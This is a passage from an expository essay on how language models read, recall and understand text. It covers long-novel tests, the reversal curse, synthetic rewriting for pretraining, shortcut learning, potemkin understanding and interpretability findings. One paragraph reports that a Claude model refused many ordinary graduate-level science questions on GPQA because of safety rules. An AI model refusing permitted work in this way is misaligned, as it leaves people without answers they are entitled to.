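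Models also have difficulty working out which grammatical rules apply to a sentence. *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied Xibe, a language of northwest China, and Chintang, a language of Nepal. The researchers gave models the relevant rules either as a list or as a step-by-step analysis of the sentence, which combined words into small phrases and small phrases into larger ones. For Chintang, the analysis raised one model's score by 23 points out of 100, as judged by another AI system. But the analyses relied on grammatical labels from human experts. Models trained to write their own analyses copied the format but made many errors.

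### Reading a whole novel

A question about a novel may depend on events hundreds of pages apart, whereas a grammar can be consulted one rule at a time. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, built a test of this called NoCha. Readers of 67 novels, nearly all from 2023 or 2024, wrote 1,001 pairs of almost identical claims about them, one true and one false. The model receives the whole book, judges one claim at a time, and gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

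NoCha's website gives an example from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. One claim is that a character called Nusis cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the other is that she can. The first is true because the object is really the cure for a poison and opens nothing. A search for the word "key" would find many passages that describe it as one, so a reader has to reinterpret earlier scenes after a later discovery.

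The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of the pairs right, and every model with public weights did worse than guessing. New readers of six of the books agreed with the answer key on 97.4% of single claims, or about 95% of pairs if their mistakes were independent. On average, the commercial models got 59.8% of pairs right when one or two sentences contained the answer and 41.6% when the whole book was needed. They also did worse on novels with elaborate invented worlds. Their explanations were often inaccurate even when the answer was right, so some of the correct answers were probably luck.

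The same generation of models had done much better on an easier test, in which the model must find an unrelated sentence hidden in a long text. GPT-4 Turbo found the sentence every time in texts of about 128,000 tokens, but it got only 40.2% of NoCha's pairs right.

The attention formula suggests one reason why length causes trouble. Suppose one token has a score of 10 and all *N* others have a score of 0. Softmax gives the important token a weight of

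e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + N)

With 1,000 other tokens, the relevant text gets 96% of the attention weight. With 127,000, the average length of a book in NoCha, it gets 15%, and the rest of the update comes from irrelevant text. A model can compensate by learning to give relevant text higher scores, but this is easier for a sentence that stands out than for twenty ordinary scenes that matter only together.

Models got much better at handling long texts in 2025. On *LongBench Pro* (2026), a test on long documents in English and Chinese, GPT-4o scored 49.4 out of 100, GPT-5 72.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.4. On the hardest questions, the two newer models scored only 48.4 and 50.8. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a similar advance on Fiction.Live, a test on complicated stories. OpenAI's o3 matched Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 128,000 tokens, but its score dropped sharply at 192,000, while Gemini's stayed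 stable.

*SagaScale* (2026) used complete novels that average more than 250,000 tokens in English. Most of the twelve models it tested still did poorly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the exception. But it used sources such as Wikipedia pages to write its questions, and a model may have already learned about a novel with a detailed Wikipedia page during pretraining. NoCha avoided most of this problem by using new books. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

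### Why a stored fact can be hard to recall

A whole library would not fit in a language model's input. If the 150 million books in Russell's estimate were as long as the novels in NoCha, they would contain about 19 trillion tokens. That is 19 million times the one million tokens that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts, but not far from the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3. To know everything in the library, a machine therefore has to store most of it in its weights.

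*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) distinguishes storing a fact from being able to extract it. A model can store a fact that appeared only once in its training text and still fail to produce it when asked.

For example, suppose the only text about an invented person, Anna Moreau, says that she grew up in Lyon, studied chemistry, disliked it and now works for a shipping firm in Hamburg. Training rewards the model for predicting "Hamburg" after the words that precede it. The model can learn to do this by linking "Hamburg" to the whole sequence, or just to the shipping firm. If somebody later asks where Anna Moreau works, the prompt contains her name but not the rest of the sequence, and training didn't require the model to link "Hamburg" to her name alone.

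If ten texts describe her in different words and in a different order, that solution stops working, because her name is the only thing they share. The simplest way to predict all ten is to connect each fact with her name. Repeating the original text ten times would not have the same effect.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported a related failure, in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how the researchers trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of the film "A Journey Through Time". When given the description of the film's director, the trained models were no more likely to produce her name than a random one.

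The loss explains this. In that sentence, training raises

p(film | Daphne Barrington)

and has no direct effect on

p(Daphne Barrington | film)

A person reads the sentence as one fact that answers both questions. In a network, the two predictions can depend on different weights, and only one of them has been trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) discusses the case of GPT-4, which could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but had trouble naming her son, although it had information about both people and understood how "mother" relates to "child".

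The failure affects facts stored in the model's weights and has little to do with an inability to reason. If the sentence about Barrington is in the input, a model can easily answer in either direction, because it can attend to both the name and the film when it processes a later question.

Changing how models are trained helps them answer reversed questions. The same 2023 analysis compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps and so can use the words on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. Further training with a method that lets a model use context in both directions raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text a second time with the word order reversed but names left intact. The models did much better on reversed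 questions and no worse on ordinary tasks.

Golovneva and colleagues also explain why a bigger dataset does not remove the problem. A few facts appear very often in text, and a vast number appear very rarely. The common facts appear in both orders, so a model learns both. However much text developers collect, it will still contain rare facts that appear in only one order. The cause therefore remains in any model that learns only to predict the next token, but it should lead to the most errors on obscure facts, and the fewest when the model can look up the text.

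### Rewriting a library before training on it

If a model needs training text that states a fact in many forms, a developer can generate that text. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang et al., 2024) started with a collection of articles and stories containing 1.3 million tokens, about as much text as ten novels. Its method, EntiGraph, lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then has GPT-4 use the document to write about how they are related. Fifty such items form 1,225 pairs, so a short document can yield much more text.

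GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens in this way, about 350 times the length of the originals. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the result and asked it questions about the documents without letting it see them. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the quantity of rewritten text doubled. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the training gave the model 80% of the improvement it would have got from seeing the documents while answering. For example, a model that scored 40% without the documents and 60% with them would score 56% after this training.

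Repeatedly rephrasing the documents soon stopped helping, as one would expect if the benefit comes from new connections. A paraphrase of Anna Moreau's biography changes the words but may keep the facts in the same order, while a paragraph on how she came to Hamburg has to link the city directly to her name.

The method needs a lot of text, since each further gain takes twice as much as the last. It also depends on open-book reading, because GPT-4 had the documents in its input when it wrote about them. If GPT-4 misread a passage, the mistake could appear in hundreds of new paragraphs, and the smaller model could learn it as fact. NELL spread errors in a similar way, though here the original documents can still be checked.

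Researchers have also looked for more efficient ways to keep what a model has read. *Cartridges* (2025) describes training a compact set of keys and values that stands in for a long text, so the model does not have to process the whole text each time. *SIEVE* (2026) describes a method meant to train the content of written instructions and explanations into the model's weights from few examples. Both papers use the Kalamang grammar as a test.

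*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating languages that people invented for fiction or international use, such as Klingon and Esperanto. Adding the relevant dictionary entries to the prompt raised one model's score for translation into English by an average of 9.8 points for languages with wholly invented words, and 5.1 points for those that borrow words from existing languages.

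Training on the translated sentences worked for all eight languages that had at least 20,000 of them. Scores for Klingon and Quenya, whose words resemble those of no other language, stayed low for the first 16,000 tokens and then rose steeply. Scores for languages with familiar words started higher and rose smoothly. Given enough examples, a model can learn a new vocabulary even when the words are unfamiliar. Few small languages have 20,000 translated sentences, so learning from a grammar would be very useful.

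### Following a manual

A reader can also show that it has learned something by acting on it. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes a program, first presented in 2011, that used the official manual of the strategy game *Civilization II* to play an open-source version of the game. The manual has 2,083 sentences and about 35,000 words, roughly a third the length of a novel.

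Before each move, the program played 500 simulated continuations of the game to estimate which actions led to good positions. A neural network also chose a sentence in the manual that seemed relevant to the current position and used its words to help judge the possible actions. If the manual recommended building cities near rivers, for example, the program could learn to favor that action when settlers stood beside one. It learned to choose both sentences and actions from the scores in the simulated games, without being told which sentences mattered.

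This gave the program a connection between words and actions that ordinary pretraining does not provide. But it had to learn the connection from scratch for one game, and what it learned about rivers in *Civilization* would not have helped it follow a recipe. It also needed a simulator that could play the game hundreds of times per move.

A current language model has already learned how people use the words in a manual, so it can start following one immediately. An agent using an unfamiliar programming library can open the documentation, write and run a command, and use the error message to correct a mistake. It doesn't need simulated games to do this, and the same model can then read the instructions for a different program.

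Documentation can contain thousands of rules, so the difficulty that Petty and colleagues found with large grammars applies here too. An agent can reduce the problem by searching for the relevant page, as a person would. It also gets feedback, because the program usually fails if the agent misreads the documentation, much as Branavan's player lost points in its simulations when it misread the text. This feedback offers less protection when a wrong command runs without an error, and it comes too late when the command deletes something.

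### Putting many sources together

Marcus and Davis thought the most valuable kind of reading was synthesis, combining facts that no single passage contains together. In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* they tested this on Google Talk to Books, a 2018 service covering 100,000 books. The service converted each sentence into a vector and returned the twenty sentences whose vectors were closest to the question's.

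The system did not list the seven Horcruxes in *Harry Potter*, the magical objects in which the villain hides parts of his soul, when asked to name them, perhaps because none of its books had all seven in one place. It also could not name the oldest Supreme Court justice in 1980. Small changes in wording made its answers worse. When the question was who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the twenty answers correctly identified Judas. None did when "betrayed" was changed to "sold out" and "pieces of silver" to "coins".

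To answer the question about the justice, a reader has to list the nine people on the court that year, find each one's date of birth and compare them. The answer is William Brennan, who was about a year and a half older than the next two. William Douglas was older still, but he had retired in 1975, so even a slightly outdated list would give the wrong answer.

Current models answer these questions easily, even when they are reworded. But complete lists of Horcruxes are now common on the web, and the chapter names Brennan, so a model may be recalling the answers. MoNaCo is a better test, with 1,315 questions that a person would need many documents to answer. Its leaderboard gives results for models that had to answer from their weights alone.

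MoNaCo scores answers by precision, the share of items in an answer that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the answer includes. A reply that names six Horcruxes, five of them real, has a precision of 83% and a recall of 71%. The F1 score combines the two and would be 77% here:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAI's o3 had the highest F1 score, 61%. Its average precision was 68% and its average recall 60%, so about a third of what it listed was wrong and it left out about two fifths of what it should have included. GPT-5 scored 60%, and GPT-4o, which was given some worked examples, scored 55%. The gap between these two models was much larger on *LongBench Pro*, where the documents were in the input. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that models have improved faster at using a text they are given than at assembling facts from memory.

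Giving a model the documents requires finding them first. In a common method called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program selects passages and adds them to the prompt. Karpinska and colleagues tried this on NoCha. On the pairs that all the commercial models had attempted, GPT-4o got 29% right with the five best passages, 51% with fifty and 58% with the whole book. *SagaScale* also found that supplying a whole novel could beat retrieval by a large margin. Letting the model run its own searches, and search again after seeing the results, overcame much of the weakness of a single search.

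About seven thousand medical papers are published each day. If an average paper has 10,000 tokens, they come to 70 million tokens, seventy times what Gemini 2.5 Pro can take in at once. A system therefore has to search for the relevant papers or summarise them in batches, and either step can lose something important.

Errors also accumulate across papers. If a model extracts the main result correctly from 95% of papers and its mistakes are independent, it will get every result right in only 36% of 20-paper reviews. At 99% accuracy, the figure is 82%. Other papers that report the same finding can help expose a mistake, but a finding that appears in only one paper can't be checked this way, which was also a problem for TextRunner.

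Russell's task of assessing President Nixon's likely impeachment from the documents available at the end of 1973 also requires a model to reach an answer that none of the documents contained. Testing a current model fairly on this task would be hard, because a model trained on later text has already learned that Nixon resigned in August 1974, and telling it to ignore this would not remove it from the weights. Researchers would have to train a model only on text from before 1974, or ask about events that are still undecided.

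A single outcome would also be weak evidence of how good the forecast was. If a model had put the chance of resignation at 30%, Nixon's resignation would not have proved it wrong. Testing this kind of reading takes many such questions, to check whether events the model considers 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and whether its forecasts are better than those of people with the same documents.

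## Evidence of fluency without understanding

A student who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one too. Critics who call language models fluent without understanding argue that this inference fails for models, which can give answers that would show an ability in a person and still lack that ability. Searle's Chinese room argument allowed for a machine that answered perfectly without understanding anything. The critics' claim is easier to test, because a model that lacks an ability should give wrong answers somewhere else.

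### Why human exams mislead

An exam covers only a tiny share of the questions someone could ask about a subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables (the right pattern is five, seven, five) will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

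To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f\**. A smallest set of questions S is a keystone if the following holds for every interpretation *f* that a person might have:

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Keystone questions are chosen so that a person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. A model might answer them all correctly with an interpretation that no person would have, and then get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

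They conclude that a human exam is a valid test of a model if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. That condition is stricter than necessary. An exam would also work if any model that misunderstood the concept, in whatever way, would get at least one question wrong. Researchers could design such an exam, but they would first have to know what mistakes models make.

If a model gets 95% on a random sample of questions from an exam written for people, it should get about 95% on other questions of the same kind. It is less certain that the model would do as well on different tasks that use the same concept, and higher exam scores do not remove this doubt. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the reports on GPT-5.6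 and Claude Opus 5 leave MMLU out.

### Shortcuts in tests of inference

One way to pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure is to use a shortcut, a pattern in the test data that happens to give the right answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models relied on three:

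- Word overlap. The second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence. Any unbroken run of words in the first sentence follows from it. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent. Any complete phrase within the first sentence follows from it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

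These shortcuts work well on MNLI, a standard collection with 392,702 training examples. The word-overlap rule gives the right answer for 2,158 of them and the wrong answer for 261, so a program that used the rule on those examples would be right 89% of the time. About half of the 261 have a "not" in the first sentence only, and a second shortcut, which treats that pattern as a contradiction, gets those right.

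McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, got nearly all of the first half right, but most of their scores on the second half were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT had scored 84% on MNLI itself, but it never gave the right answer when the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

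Online workers also found HANS difficult. They got 76% right, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, though three linguists got 97% on HANS. But the workers did equally well on both halves of HANS, so they were not using the models' shortcuts.

Other researchers had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore thought it had the relevant information but had not learned from MNLI to use it for inference. When they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%, BERT did very well on the test. Some of this improvement came from a new shortcut. In one experiment, they left out passive sentences where the inference is valid but kept those where it is not, and BERT then rejected every valid inference from a passive sentence.

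Larger pretrained models later did much better on HANS without any such examples. Current models handle sentences like these easily, though the test has been online since 2019 and may be in their training data. These particular shortcuts have mostly gone, but what caused them has not changed. Training still reinforces whatever lowers the loss, and a simple rule that is nearly always right lowers it a great deal.

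### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models can use the concepts they define. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then fills a gap in a poem with a word that does not rhyme and, when asked, correctly says that it does not.

The main test covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then classified examples, such as by saying whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme like "worm" and "swarm"). They also generated examples that met certain conditions and edited examples, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

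The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, where guessing is right half the time, the researchers double the figure so that a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance.

Suppose a model defines slant rhyme correctly, then misclassifies three of ten word pairs. Its error rate of 30% is doubled to give a potemkin rate of 0.6 for classification. If it also edits five examples and gets two wrong, its potemkin rate for editing is 0.4, since the error rate for editing is not doubled. If it had defined slant rhyme incorrectly, none of these answers would count toward either rate.

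| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The overall rate of 0.55 for classification means the models misclassified 27.5% of the examples. The figures for generating are based on at most 32 answers per model, so chance could explain most of the differences between models in that column.

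Results by subject suggest that these averages combine several problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases, but it misclassified 31% of the examples it was given. The examples it had to classify were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a majority of three psychologists decided the correct answers. A model that can produce a bias on request and remove it from a text probably understands the bias. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable disagreements about ambiguous posts.

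Game theory showed the reverse pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified 82% of the examples correctly but failed every time it had to generate one. The task could require a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse) and no repeated numbers. A student who understood the concept could easily make a mistake in such a table.

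Requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, before crediting it with understanding helped only a little. Models that met this requirement still often made mistakes on the next ten examples. This is better evidence of fluency without understanding than the main table, because a teacher would usually be satisfied that a student who could define and apply a concept understood it.

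The researchers also tested whether models were consistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to classify it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. The rate was about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which both write out their reasoning before they answer.

A last test started with MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. For each one, the model wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also graded versions of those answers to which it had deliberately added an error. The grades were wrong 31% of the time, and o3-mini's were wrong about as often as the other models'. In one case, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

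Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound, on the grounds that a model that understood the concept would neither give a wrong answer nor reject a right one. But a student who understands a subject can also make a mistake and then reject their own answer when checking their homework.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. The rates for game theory have probably fallen most. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and a table of payoffs is much easier than an olympiad problem. It is harder to guess how much the other rates have changed.

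### Rewording familiar problems

Another way to test for understanding is to change a familiar problem slightly and see whether the answer changes as it should. Ullman did this with his transparent bag of popcorn, and Keller and Eisenmann describe two more such tests. In 2023 van Duijn and colleagues found that large models could pass a standard test about what one character in a story thinks another believes, but did not always pass reworded versions. In 2024 Chen and colleagues wrote new tests about other people's beliefs and intentions. GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on each task, although another group had found it as good as people on published false-belief stories.

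Part of such a gap can come from memorization, if the original problem was in the training data. The new version can also be harder, as the online workers' lower scores on HANS show. A fair test therefore has to give both versions to people as well as models and compare how far each group's scores fall.

The errors with "not" described earlier are also evidence of fluency without understanding. Adding "not" to a question should change the answer, but a model may still give the same one.

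### Confident fabrication

Language models can give specific, detailed descriptions of events that never happened. When a person gives that kind of detail, listeners usually assume that the person was there or heard about it from someone who was. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, explain that invented detail is to be expected from a system trained to write plausible continuations, whether or not they are true. They add that models trained to cite sources sometimes cite them inaccurately.

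In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), raters checked the scenes in AI-written diary entries about a real person's life against the documented record. One 2026 model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic wrote entries for 60 days, using a template, some sample entries and a quotation for each day. Every entry by both models failed the check, as the entries from 2025 had. When a model also received source texts about the person's life, 83.3% of the entries still failed.

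This is a serious fault in a memoir, but it is weak evidence that the models lack understanding. They were asked for a diary and given hardly any facts, so a human ghostwriter would also have had to invent scenes or refuse. Inventing a believable day takes some grasp of how people spend their time. It is more worrying that some failures remained when the models had source texts, since a careful writer would have kept to the sources.

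Fabrication supports a narrower version of the charge, that confidence and detail are much less reliable signs of knowledge in a model than in a person.

### Mistakes and missing abilities

People also memorise definitions they cannot apply. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to the idea of a keystone and complains that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their test to people. They only picked out examples of mistakes they thought no person who understood the concept would make. Without human scores, nobody can say how much of a potemkin rate of 0.4 is peculiar to machines. The post still expresses doubt that people would do as badly as the models, and calls the models' self-contradictions the more interesting result.

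A second reply relies on the distinction linguists draw between competence, which is an ability, and performance, which is what somebody does with it on a particular occasion. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". When asked whether Jerry played the violin, some said yes, although that isn't what the sentence means. These people understood English but misread the sentence.

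Models can also score badly for reasons unrelated to ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports an extreme case from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Fable 5 refused many of the questions because of Anthropic's safety rules. It scored 56% when refusals counted as wrong and 93% when an older Claude model answered the refused questions.

This reply could excuse any failure if used carelessly, but researchers can test it. If a model has an ability and something is getting in the way, it should succeed once they remove the obstacle without giving away the answer. When Pi and colleagues spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see, many of the errors about beliefs disappeared. Errors that persist after such changes are better evidence that the ability is missing.

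### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues argue that people in this debate have confused two abilities. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. A speaker with formal competence says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", not "is asleep", even though "bedroom" is singular and closer to the verb. The same speaker knows that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of situations and understanding other people.

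In people, language and other kinds of thinking depend on different parts of the brain. Brain scans show that a network of areas, usually on the left side, responds when people read or listen to sentences but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can still play chess and do sums. People with semantic dementia can speak fluently even after forgetting that pumpkins are orange.

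Mahowald and colleagues argue that it is a fallacy to infer that a fluent machine can think, though the assumption is easy to make because most fluent people can. They also reject the opposite inference, that a model that reasons badly must be a bad model of language. In their view, models had come close to human level in formal competence in English (knowledge of its rules and patterns), and GPT-2 and BERT already had much of it. Functional competence (using language for tasks such as reasoning) was patchy. For example, GPT-4 could multiply small numbers but not large ones, and other models sometimes wrote that Arthur had no dog and then described the dog.

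*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms for language and thought in the adult brain do not show that the two develop separately in a child. Language may shape thinking in ways that studies of adults with aphasia would miss. This weakens the argument from brain evidence, but the distinction between language and thought is still useful for describing what a model can and cannot do.

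Mahowald and colleagues' judgment that models have patchy functional competence is now out of date, at least for reasoning. Olympiad problems are new each year and require complete proofs, so a model cannot solve them just by writing good English. But they also argued that predicting words would not be enough for functional competence, and that developers would need other training or external tools. That argument has held up fairly well, since much of the recent progress in reasoning came from reinforcement learning.

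### Grading understanding by mechanism

Researchers can examine how a model computes its answers, since the answers alone may not show how it reached them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) defines understanding as a grasp of how things are connected and distinguishes three levels of it.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activation in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The pattern also affects what the model writes. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

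The next level, state-of-the-world understanding, means connecting concepts into facts, like the bridge being in San Francisco, and keeping track of facts that change. The main evidence that models can track changing facts is the Othello model described earlier. Even that model seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by then.

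Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that explains them. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. At first the model memorised its training examples and failed on new ones, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the new ones right.

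When the researchers examined its weights, they found that it treated numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock. It added two numbers by adding their angles, then gave each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over five different values of *k*. For 55 + 71, the right answer, 13, gets the highest possible value of 1 from every term. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 12 gets 0.998, which is almost as high. With *k* = 20 it would get only 0.44. Using several values of *k* therefore separates the right answer clearly from all the others. This method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs the model has never seen.

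Beckmann and Queloz describe large language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from real rules to crude shortcuts. To add 36 and 59, a version of Claude 3.5 used one mechanism to estimate that the sum was around 92 and others to work out its last digit, and together these gave 95. The mechanisms can also conflict and cause errors. Researchers found one that correctly determines whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but others that respond to how believable the statements are can override it. This makes a model less likely to accept a valid argument with an implausible conclusion, such as that some apples are institutions.

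People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice and override a misleading habit, and that they look for a few principles that explain many facts. Models can store a huge number of shortcuts and are under little pressure to discard them. A long run of correct answers therefore does not show whether a model is applying a principle or a collection of shortcuts that happen to give the same answers.

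Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by removing weights that mattered only for particular inputs and keeping those that many inputs share. The model became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. So at least part of its reasoning did not depend on memorised passages.

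Tracing a model's internal computation can settle cases that exams cannot, but it is slow. The clearest example of a learned principle comes from a tiny network that does one kind of sum, and researchers have traced only a small part of what any large model does.

### What survives of the charge

The evidence indicates that language models have more than fluency. When researchers changed a model's internal record of a game board, its moves changed to match, and models solve hard problems whose solutions had not been published before. The claim that models have formal competence without functional competence was reasonable for GPT-2 but is far too broad for current models.

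It is still plausible, as a weaker claim, that a correct answer from a model is less evidence about its other answers than the same answer from a person would be. This can be true even of a model that knows far more than any person. A model may know the capital of Spain and understand the word "not" in most sentences, yet fail to combine the two. Vafa's model of taxi routes showed the same unevenness on a smaller scale, since it gave accurate directions but its map contained impossible streets.

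To refute this version, researchers could ask current models and people to define the same new concepts, then classify, generate and edit fresh examples of them. They would compare error rates on the examples only among those who had defined the concept correctly, then repeat the tasks in different words. If the models made no more mistakes than the people, and rewording affected both equally, a good definition would be as reliable a sign of understanding in a model as in a person. The result would have to hold across many fields, including some where models have had little practice.

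## How much of human-level AI came with language

Despite these gaps, language models now read well enough for researchers to test the three claims in the old argument: that language understanding was necessary for human-level AI, that it was nearly sufficient, and that it needed a new idea.

### Ability without language

Several of AI's best-known successes involved no reading. In 2017 the laboratory DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that received the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi but no human games or advice on strategy. It learned by playing against itself, training a neural network to predict which moves were good and who would win. It then beat the strongest existing program in each game.

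DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Russell has called the protein-folding models perhaps the most important AI result of recent years, and points out that they have little to do with large language models.

Even general puzzle-solving is possible without language, up to a point. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. To solve ARC-AGI-2's abstract reasoning puzzles, AlexNot searches for a short program that accounts for the examples it is given. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. The score is low, and the search relied on pattern-matchers that supplied basic knowledge in advance.

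So a machine can match or exceed human ability in a demanding field without language, but none of these systems can do the full range of intellectual tasks. AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself because a board game has exact rules and a definite winner. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had taken decades to work out. For AlphaZero to play draughts, someone has to program the rules, whereas a language model can start from the rulebook.

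Developers built today's most general systems on language models. These systems got most of their knowledge from text, as Russell expected. People can also use text to give them tasks that nobody had planned for. Russell's argument emphasised this less, but it may matter just as much.

This supports the claim that language was necessary in practice, but it does not rule out other routes. Text was the largest and cheapest store of human knowledge, so developers would probably have tried it early even if alternatives existed. A machine that learned mainly from video, or from acting in a simulated world, might also become general, though nobody has yet built one that is close to general.

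### What followed once models could read

Bostrom made the bolder claim that human-level AI was at most a very short step beyond adult-level language understanding. The best evidence for it comes from mathematics and computer science.

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices, and some methods are faster than trying them all. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every method still needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero.

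Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and smaller factors, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^(n × log log n / √log n)

steps. The fraction that multiplies *n* takes the place of *c*. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when *n* is 2¹⁶, 0.5 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶ and about 0.06 when *n* is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It keeps shrinking towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*, which the hypothesis had ruled out.

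It shrinks far too slowly to be of practical use. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a figure with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem. The algorithm also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The refutation matters for theory because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer work, although their conclusions may still be true.

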